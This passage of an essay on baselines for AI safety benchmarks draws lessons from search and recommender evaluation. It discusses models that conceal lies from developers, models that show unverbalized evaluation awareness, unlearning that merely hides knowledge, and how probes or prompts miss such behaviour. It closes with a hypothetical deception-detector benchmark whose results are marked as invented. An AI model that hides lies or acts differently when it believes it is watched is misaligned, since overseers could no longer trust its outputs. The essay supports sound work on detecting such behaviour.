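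A new SAE should therefore have to beat neurons picked in this way, and SAEBench's 0.65 for single activation entries may be too low a baseline. Each MLP neuron passes through its own nonlinear step, which makes it more likely to line up with a concept than the entries SAEBench used. It is not yet known whether the best SAEs would still beat these neurons.

### General capability as a baseline for safety scores

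A bigger model may score higher on a test of truthful answers because its developers made it more honest, or just because it knows more facts. Comparing the developers' method with a competing safety method doesn't show which is true, because both methods may benefit from a more capable model.

*Safetywashing* correlates dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general knowledge and reasoning, and with the computation used to train them. Many of the safety benchmarks correlate highly with both. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

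Here is how such a correlation works, using ranks. Suppose six models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3, 6 and 5 on a safety test. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 4, so the rank correlation is

$$1-\frac{6\times 4}{6\,(6^2-1)}=0.89$$

A model's capability would nearly determine its rank on the safety test. Capability can then serve as a baseline, much as BM25 does in BEIR. If 10 extra points of capability usually go with 8 extra points on the safety test, a new model with 20 more points of capability should gain 16 on safety even without a new safety method. If it gains 18, only 2 of those points can be attributed to the method.

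A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. Knowing more medicine, for example, makes a chatbot's medical answers safer. Newer models have also usually had both more computation and more safety training, so capability and safety scores could rise together even if capability had no effect on safety. A fairer test of a safety method would compare the same model with and without it, which holds capability roughly fixed.

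A low correlation with capability is not enough either, because a benchmark that gave every model a random score would also have almost no correlation with it. Researchers who want a safety test that is separate from capability also have to show that it gives consistent results and that its scores change when somebody deliberately makes a model less safe. The correlations date from 2024 and would have to be recalculated for current models.

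Capability affects some safety tests more directly. In unlearning, researchers try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and they often measure success by how poorly it then answers questions on topics such as biological weapons. If the model couldn't answer the questions beforehand, unlearning can't lower its score. Karvonen and colleagues could use only one of the existing question sets for their unlearning test, because the small Gemma 2 model did too poorly on the others before any unlearning.

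A fall in the benchmark score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, either, because a method that only hides the knowledge can also lower the score. Shone and Dunlap examined models that had gone through unlearning on cybersecurity questions and found that most of the methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

### Reading activations or reading the text

For many safety tasks, the simple baseline is a language model that reads the other model's output. If a chatbot's answer contradicts a document in the same conversation, the baseline can spot the lie without access to the chatbot's activations. A probe on those activations is worth the extra work only if it catches cases the baseline misses or uses much less compute.

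Evaluation awareness sometimes leaves little trace in the text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where it believed it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention this. Their method trains one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Like an SAE, it's an autoencoder, but it encodes the activation as a passage of text instead of a list of features.

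They also used an automated benchmark in which AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with these descriptions did better than the baselines and could succeed even without seeing the misaligned model's training data. This benchmark tests the whole auditing job, so it is closer to practical use than classifying sentences or finding a carried 1.

A written description may be only a sensible guess about what a model would be thinking. The model that writes it starts as a copy of the model under study, and activations contain a lot of information about the text that produced them, so it could recover the gist of a conversation and guess from that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods for this sort of reason. A direct control would give another copy of the same model only the text, ask it for the same kind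 of description, and compare how often an auditor reaches the right answer with each description.

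## 2025 to 2026: which lessons carry over to AI safety

Search and recommender researchers drew five lessons from their failed comparisons: run a cheap method on the same data, tune it as hard as the new one, publish baselines that others can run, keep tests fixed so that scores compare across years, and make good baselines a condition of publication. In those fields, people can judge a result by reading it, and a test from 2004 still works. AI safety researchers often have neither advantage, so some of the lessons need to be changed before they carry over.

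### A cheap method on the same data

Comparing new methods with simple baselines is the lesson with the best track record. Simple methods beat 11 of the 12 neural recommenders that Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues could rerun. On AxBench, prompting beat sparse autoencoders at steering language models, and a classifier based on word counts nearly matched the best methods for detecting concepts.

The lesson from information retrieval is harder to apply when researchers want to understand a model. A TREC assessor can read a document and decide whether it answers the topic, but nobody can tell by looking at a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature whether the model uses the concept the feature seems to represent. Neuronpedia's descriptions of these features don't settle the question, because they are guesses generated by a language model.

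One way around this is to plant the answer. Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to contain a known circuit, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. But a planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. Another way is to use the explanation to predict what editing the features will do, as in MIB's test with the carried 1. A method that uses little compute can attempt the same edit.

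Any paper that claims to detect, steer or predict something should include a simple baseline. If a paper only offers an interpretation, a random control is more useful, because there is no task yet on which to test a simple method against it.

Safety researchers also often use a language model as the judge, and its mistakes may not affect all methods equally. Suppose two steering methods both succeed on 60% of requests, but the judge misses 10% of one method's successes and 2% of the other's. The measured rates are then 54% and 58.8%, a gap of almost five points caused entirely by the judge's errors. If people graded about 330 answers from each method, they would find roughly 200 real successes for each, enough to reveal such a difference in the judge's errors. Search researchers have the same worry, and *Frontiers of Information Access Experimentation for Research and Education* (Bauer,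 Carterette and colleagues, 2023) reports on a working group that discussed when machines could replace human assessors.

### Baselines that assume a cooperative model

A simple baseline is informative only if someone could use it in the situation the new method is for. This requirement seldom came up in search, because BM25 needs only the query and the documents. It matters much more in safety research, because prompting works only if the model follows the prompt.

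Suppose a researcher wants to catch a model's lies, and compares a probe with simply asking the model whether its last answer was honest. When the model lies because a prompt told it to, it readily admits this, and asking catches 95% of the lies. When its training has given it a reason to hide its lies, asking catches only 5%. The probe catches 70% in both cases. If a share $h$ of the test lies are hidden ones, asking catches

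$$0.95\,(1-h)+0.05\,h=0.95-0.90\,h$$

of the total. Asking therefore beats the probe on any test where fewer than 28% of the lies are hidden. With 10% hidden, it wins by 86% to 70%, and a researcher who looked only at the average would drop the probe, although it is much better at catching the lies that matter most.

On the other hand, "our method is for uncooperative models" is a very convenient excuse for losing to a prompt. The claim needs a test of its own:

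1. Train copies of a model to conceal something and deny it when asked, and check that they do.
2. Fix the settings of every method, then run them all on both the cooperative model and the concealing copies.
3. On the concealing copies, compare the new method with the best baseline that doesn't rely on the model's honesty.

The third step, which is easy to skip, matters because a second language model can look for lies in the transcript without the first model's cooperation. If a probe does better than asking the first model but worse than the second model, then not needing cooperation is no reason to prefer the probe.

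The follow-up to AxBench came fairly close to such a test, and found that steering held up better than prompting against hostile users. But the problem there was that the model obeyed those users, so the result doesn't settle the case of a model that hides something from its developers.

The new method may also depend on the model's cooperation without anybody noticing. A probe trained only on lies that the model told on request may miss lies that the model conceals. Copies trained to conceal may be worse at it than a model that learned concealment on its own. Failure on these copies is therefore strong evidence against a method, while success is weaker evidence for it.

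Other baselines have conditions too:

| Baseline | What it needs | When it is inadmissible |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | An honest answer | The model has a reason to hide something |
| A second model that reads the transcript | Signs of the lie in the text | Nobody may keep or share transcripts |
| A classifier trained on known lies | Labelled examples | Nobody has examples of this kind of lie |
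| A probe | Access to activations | An outside tester can only chat with the model |

If the text lacked signs, the second model would be a poor detector but still an admissible baseline. A probe's developers would need to show that this model fails.

Researchers should report inadmissible baselines as well, clearly marked. Their scores show how much performance a user gives up by not trusting the model.

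### Matching tuning budgets

Better training and tuning raised the average score of AxBench's trained steering vector 25-fold. Most differences between methods are much smaller than that, so training and tuning baselines well matters at least as much for safety benchmarks as for recommender research.

Giving every method the same number of settings doesn't work well when one method is a prompt. Reading ten failed answers and rewriting the prompt once may improve results more than trying 35 values of steering strength. Giving every method equal computing time favours fast methods and ignores the researcher's time. A budget also can't help if the search covers the wrong range of values, as Pi-Serini's unusual BM25 settings showed.

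Publishing each method's best validation score after 1, 5, 20 and 50 attempts would be more informative. Under the simplified assumptions used earlier for the best of $n$ settings, going from one attempt to two raises the expected best score by 0.56 standard deviations, while going from 50 to 100 adds only 0.26. A somewhat larger budget for the new method probably doesn't matter much if the baseline's score has leveled off, but if it is still rising, the baseline needed more attempts before the comparison. An AI agent could write and revise the prompts for every method with a fixed number of model calls, which would at least make the effort measurable.

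*Best-Practices for Offline Evaluations of Recommender Systems*, by Beel, Jannach and colleagues, proposes similar disclosures. Researchers would report the range of settings they searched, either the number they tried or the time they spent, and any differences in how they tuned the methods.

When a language model is the judge, heavy tuning, such as 50 rounds of revision, may also overfit a prompt to that judge's scoring. A different model or human graders should grade the final test.

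### Baselines that others can run

A published score is of limited use if nobody can reproduce it, which can happen even at TREC. *From Baseline to Top Performer* (2023) describes an attempt to rerun the organisers' own baseline from a 2021 TREC task on conversational search. The original ranked lists weren't in the archive. The researchers tried three versions of the baseline, and the best version's nDCG@3 was still 9% below the published score, although its recall was 2% higher. That version used default BM25 settings rather than the ones the organisers had reported.

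A prompting baseline can be rerun only while its model is available, and companies withdraw old models, whereas BM25 still runs more than 30 years after its invention. AxBench avoided this problem by using Gemma 2, whose weights anyone can download. For a closed model, the benchmark's makers can save every answer so that others can at least grade the answers again, as Hsu and colleagues did with the BrowseComp-Plus agents, but nobody can test a better prompt once the model is withdrawn.

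Some safety baselines are also dangerous to publish. A strong attack on a model's safeguards is a good baseline for research on new attacks, but criminals could use it too. Zobel and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem with companies' private search logs, and suggested that trusted independent sites hold the data and license it to researchers. The same arrangement could work for attacks.

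With those exceptions, this lesson carries over almost unchanged. But code alone doesn't guarantee a good baseline. The ACM RecSys 2026 *Call for Contributions* suggests some standard software, but warns authors not to assume that third-party versions of a method are correct.

### Fixed tests and changing models

Robust04 shows the value of an old test, because researchers could compare a BERT ranker's 2019 score directly with a record from 2009. TREC as a whole has been less helpful for such comparisons. Zobel and colleagues argue that its organisers, who build new collections every year, should have made tracking progress part of their job.

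Safety researchers can't simply freeze a test, because the model they study is part of the test. A detector that perfectly identifies Gemma 2's lies might be useless on a model from 2026. A public test can also end up in a model's training data, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

They can keep the baselines fixed instead. Suppose that in 2026 a set of standard detectors averages 0.78 on a benchmark, with a standard deviation of 0.04 between detectors, and the best new method scores 0.86. In 2027 the organisers switch to a newer model. They train the same standard detectors on it, which now average 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the best new method scores 0.79. The top score has fallen, but relative to the standard detectors it has risen:

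$$\frac{0.86-0.78}{0.04}=2.0\qquad\qquad\frac{0.79-0.66}{0.05}=2.6$$

Zobel and colleagues used this kind of standardisation to compare TREC years. The rise could still be misleading, because the old detectors may simply be a poor fit for the new model. To check this, the organisers can also run the 2027 method on the 2026 model. Each edition should therefore include at least one model from the previous edition.

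So a weaker form of this lesson carries over, with fixed baselines and overlapping models in place of a fixed test. Even then, people will eventually learn to do well on the benchmark without getting better at the real task, as Zobel warned search researchers in a talk that Bauer and colleagues summarise.

### What conferences ask for now

In 2018 Lin wanted conferences to ban weak baselines. Current rules are much milder, and most of them concern documentation:

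| Venue | Main requirement | Rule on baselines |
|---|---|---|
| RecSys 2026, main track | Encourages authors to share code and data, which reviewers may ignore | None in the call itself, which links to a separate checklist |
| RecSys 2026, reproducibility papers | Rejects papers without code and data before review | Papers must add something new, such as a comparison with other baselines |
| ECIR 2026, reproducibility papers | Reviewers assess whether code and data are available and complete | Reviewers assess whether baselines are representative and well tuned |
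| NeurIPS 2026, checklist | 16 questions, including how authors chose their settings | Asks for baseline code, but accepts "no" |
| NeurIPS 2026, benchmark papers | Strongly encourages code | A new benchmark needn't include a method that beats a baseline |
| ACL checklist, EMNLP 2025 | 23 questions, including one on the search for good settings | No question about which baselines to use |

ECIR is the main European conference on search, NeurIPS is a large machine learning conference, and EMNLP is a conference run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). SIGIR has similar arrangements. Its *Call for Resource & Reproducibility Papers* for 2025 gives these papers a separate track, and ACM SIGIR awards badges for shared code and data to papers that reviewers have already accepted.

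The clearest rule about tuning is in ECIR's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, and it applies to people who check other researchers' work. The main RecSys call has no such explicit rule for people who propose new recommenders. NeurIPS rejects papers that omit its checklist, but answering "no" is generally not grounds for rejection. None of the checklist's 16 questions is about whether authors included a simple method or tuned it.

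### What the rules changed

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to check the documentation in 56,800 papers from five AI conferences. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. To see whether checklists contributed, they compared how fast seven kinds of documentation spread at each conference before and after it introduced a checklist or similar guideline. Only 15 of the 35 trends rose faster afterwards, which gives no statistical evidence of an effect.

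This is a hard test for a checklist to pass. By 2024, 91% of the papers used open datasets, so that figure couldn't keep rising at its old rate. ICML's checklist dates from 2023, which left only two years of data, and ICLR had only an optional statement. At NeurIPS, which introduced the first of these checklists in 2019, five of the seven trends sped up. Reporting of hardware rose by 0.8 percentage points a year before the checklist and by almost 12 after it. Authors can describe their hardware in one sentence, which may be why the checklist worked there, but tuning a baseline takes far more effort.

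Many authors seem to fill in checklists carelessly. Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected 73,922 answers from EMNLP 2025 papers for *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* In the main track, 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" were poor, often very brief or empty. About 6% of all checklists contained contradictory answers.

Authors also have a reason to tick "yes". *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) analysed 10,405 earlier checklist responses and found that papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, except those with "yes" for every question. The researchers suspected that authors had misdescribed those papers. They also found signs that reporting may have improved, and most reviewers described the checklist as useful. By contrast, *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that only 34% of NeurIPS 2019 reviewers who answered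 the question found the responses useful for evaluating a paper.

None of these studies measured whether baselines improved, but the recommender audits suggest that they didn't, at least in the areas audited, since papers from 2023 and 2024 had the same faults as those from 2015 to 2018. Even in the RecSys reproducibility track, Said and Bellogín found that 29 of 50 papers didn't report how they split their data. Only 17 of the 50 reran a single earlier paper, so the track covers a small part of the literature.

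*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that a checklist "verifies intention, not execution". This seems true of baselines, since a reviewer can confirm that a paper describes 50 settings but not that the authors tried them.

Conference rules would also miss a lot of safety research. Anthropic published its articles on neurons itself, and Cammarata's argument about them appeared as an essay. Funders could set conditions for some of this work, and so could benchmark owners, who can keep scores submitted without code off their leaderboards.

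A rule that new methods must beat the baseline would be a mistake, because it would exclude early ideas, as well as methods that are designed for uncooperative models and lose on ordinary tests. It would also give authors even more reason to weaken the baseline. Requiring authors to report a tuned baseline, whether or not their method beats it, avoids the first problem but not the second. Bauer and colleagues also describe a proposal for results-blind reviewing, in which reviewers judge the hypotheses and planned experiment before seeing any scores. Authors would then have much less to gain from a weak baseline. Results-blind reviewing is the most promising version of the lesson, but it needs to be tried in safety research before anyone makes it compulsory.

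### Who could play NIST's part

NIST is a credible organiser for TREC because it doesn't sell a search engine. Safety research has several possible organisers, but each has a weakness.

AI companies have the models, computing power and access to activations to run safety benchmarks, but they would be testing their own products and methods. University groups have built most of the benchmarks described here, but they often enter their own methods too (AxBench introduced ReFT-r1), and students leave when they graduate. A conference can recruit volunteers for a competition. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to favour competitions that leave lasting resources and not just a leaderboard, but somebody still has to maintain those resources.

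Government institutes are the closest match. The US government has an AI testing centre inside NIST itself, and Britain has its AI Security Institute. Both have tested companies' models, and neither sells models of its own. But comparing research methods differs from testing a model before release, and it needs openness that security work doesn't always allow. A change of government can also change the institutes' priorities.

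Researchers from several universities could design the test and choose the baselines, while a public institute could hold the hidden data and run everybody's code. *Overcoming Methodological Challenges in Information Retrieval and Recommender Systems* (Bauer, Fröbe and colleagues, 2023) recommends this sort of software submission for shared search tasks. It might also help with closed models, because the institute could send a detector to the company and get back only the detector's scores. But the company would have to agree, and the institute would need some way to check that the company had run the right model.

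### A benchmark for deception detectors

A hypothetical benchmark shows how these pieces could fit together. Its task is to score each answer from a language model by how likely it is to be a lie. It covers three models with public weights, and at least one of them stays in the next edition.

The benchmark labels an answer a lie if it is false and the same model reliably gives the true answer when it has no reason to hide it. Honest mistakes don't count as lies, and the benchmark includes them as negative examples. Without them, a fact-checker could do well even if it couldn't detect deception. People check a random sample of the labels.

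The test data for each model contains 500 lies that a prompt requested, 500 lies from copies of the model trained to conceal something, and 5,000 honest answers, of which 1,000 are mistaken. The lies from these copies cover different subjects from those in the training and validation data. For instance, a detector tuned on lies about faulty code might be tested on lies about sales figures.

The score is the share of lies a detector catches when it flags 1% of honest answers. Even a 1% rate produces many false alarms. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, a detector that catches 70% of lies will flag seven lies and about 100 honest answers in every 10,000.

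The trivial baselines are answer length and a bag of words. The simple ones are a logistic regression probe and asking the model, though asking is marked as inadmissible for concealed lies. The strong ones are a second language model with a carefully tuned prompt and a probe that learns how much weight to give each word.

One random control trains the probe on shuffled labels. A detector with no information would catch about 1% of the lies. If the shuffled probes often catch many more, lies and honest answers probably differ in some crude way that almost any direction can detect. Another control gives the transcript to an honest copy of the model and trains the same probe on that copy's activations. The copy processed the lie but didn't generate it, so this probe's score shows how much a probe can learn from the text alone.

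Every method gets the same tuning budget of 50 attempts on the validation data, with a common limit on computing time. Its developers publish the best score after 1, 5, 20 and 50 attempts. The benchmark's five tunable baselines need 750 runs across the three models. At an average of ten minutes each, that is 125 hours on one graphics processor.

The results for one model might look like this (the figures are invented):

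| Method | Requested lies caught | Concealed lies caught |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 2% | 2% |
| Bag of words | 30% | 6% |
| Asking the model | 90% | 4% |
| Second model reading the transcript | 85% | 40% |
| Simple probe on an honest copy | 70% | 38% |
| Simple probe | 75% | 52% |
| Probe that learns which words to look at | 77% | 52% |
| New method | 72% | 60% |

On requested lies, the new method scores 18 points lower than asking the model, and also lower than both ordinary probes. On concealed lies, it beats every baseline. It leads the second model by 20 points, but the probes already account for 12 of those, so leaving them out of the table would make the advance look much larger. The remaining eight-point lead has a 95% confidence interval of roughly two to 14 points, if the answers are independent. That would be a real but modest advance, and good evidence that the method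 is worth having for uncooperative models.

The benchmark's owner would be a public institute that enters no methods of its own, holds the hidden test data and has funding for at least five years. It would rerun all the baselines whenever a new model is added or someone submits better settings, and keep the old scores published with their dates. It would also pay a prize to anyone who substantially improves a baseline on the validation data and confirms the gain on the hidden test. The Netflix Prize worked in much the same way, and a few thousand dollars a year might be enough here.
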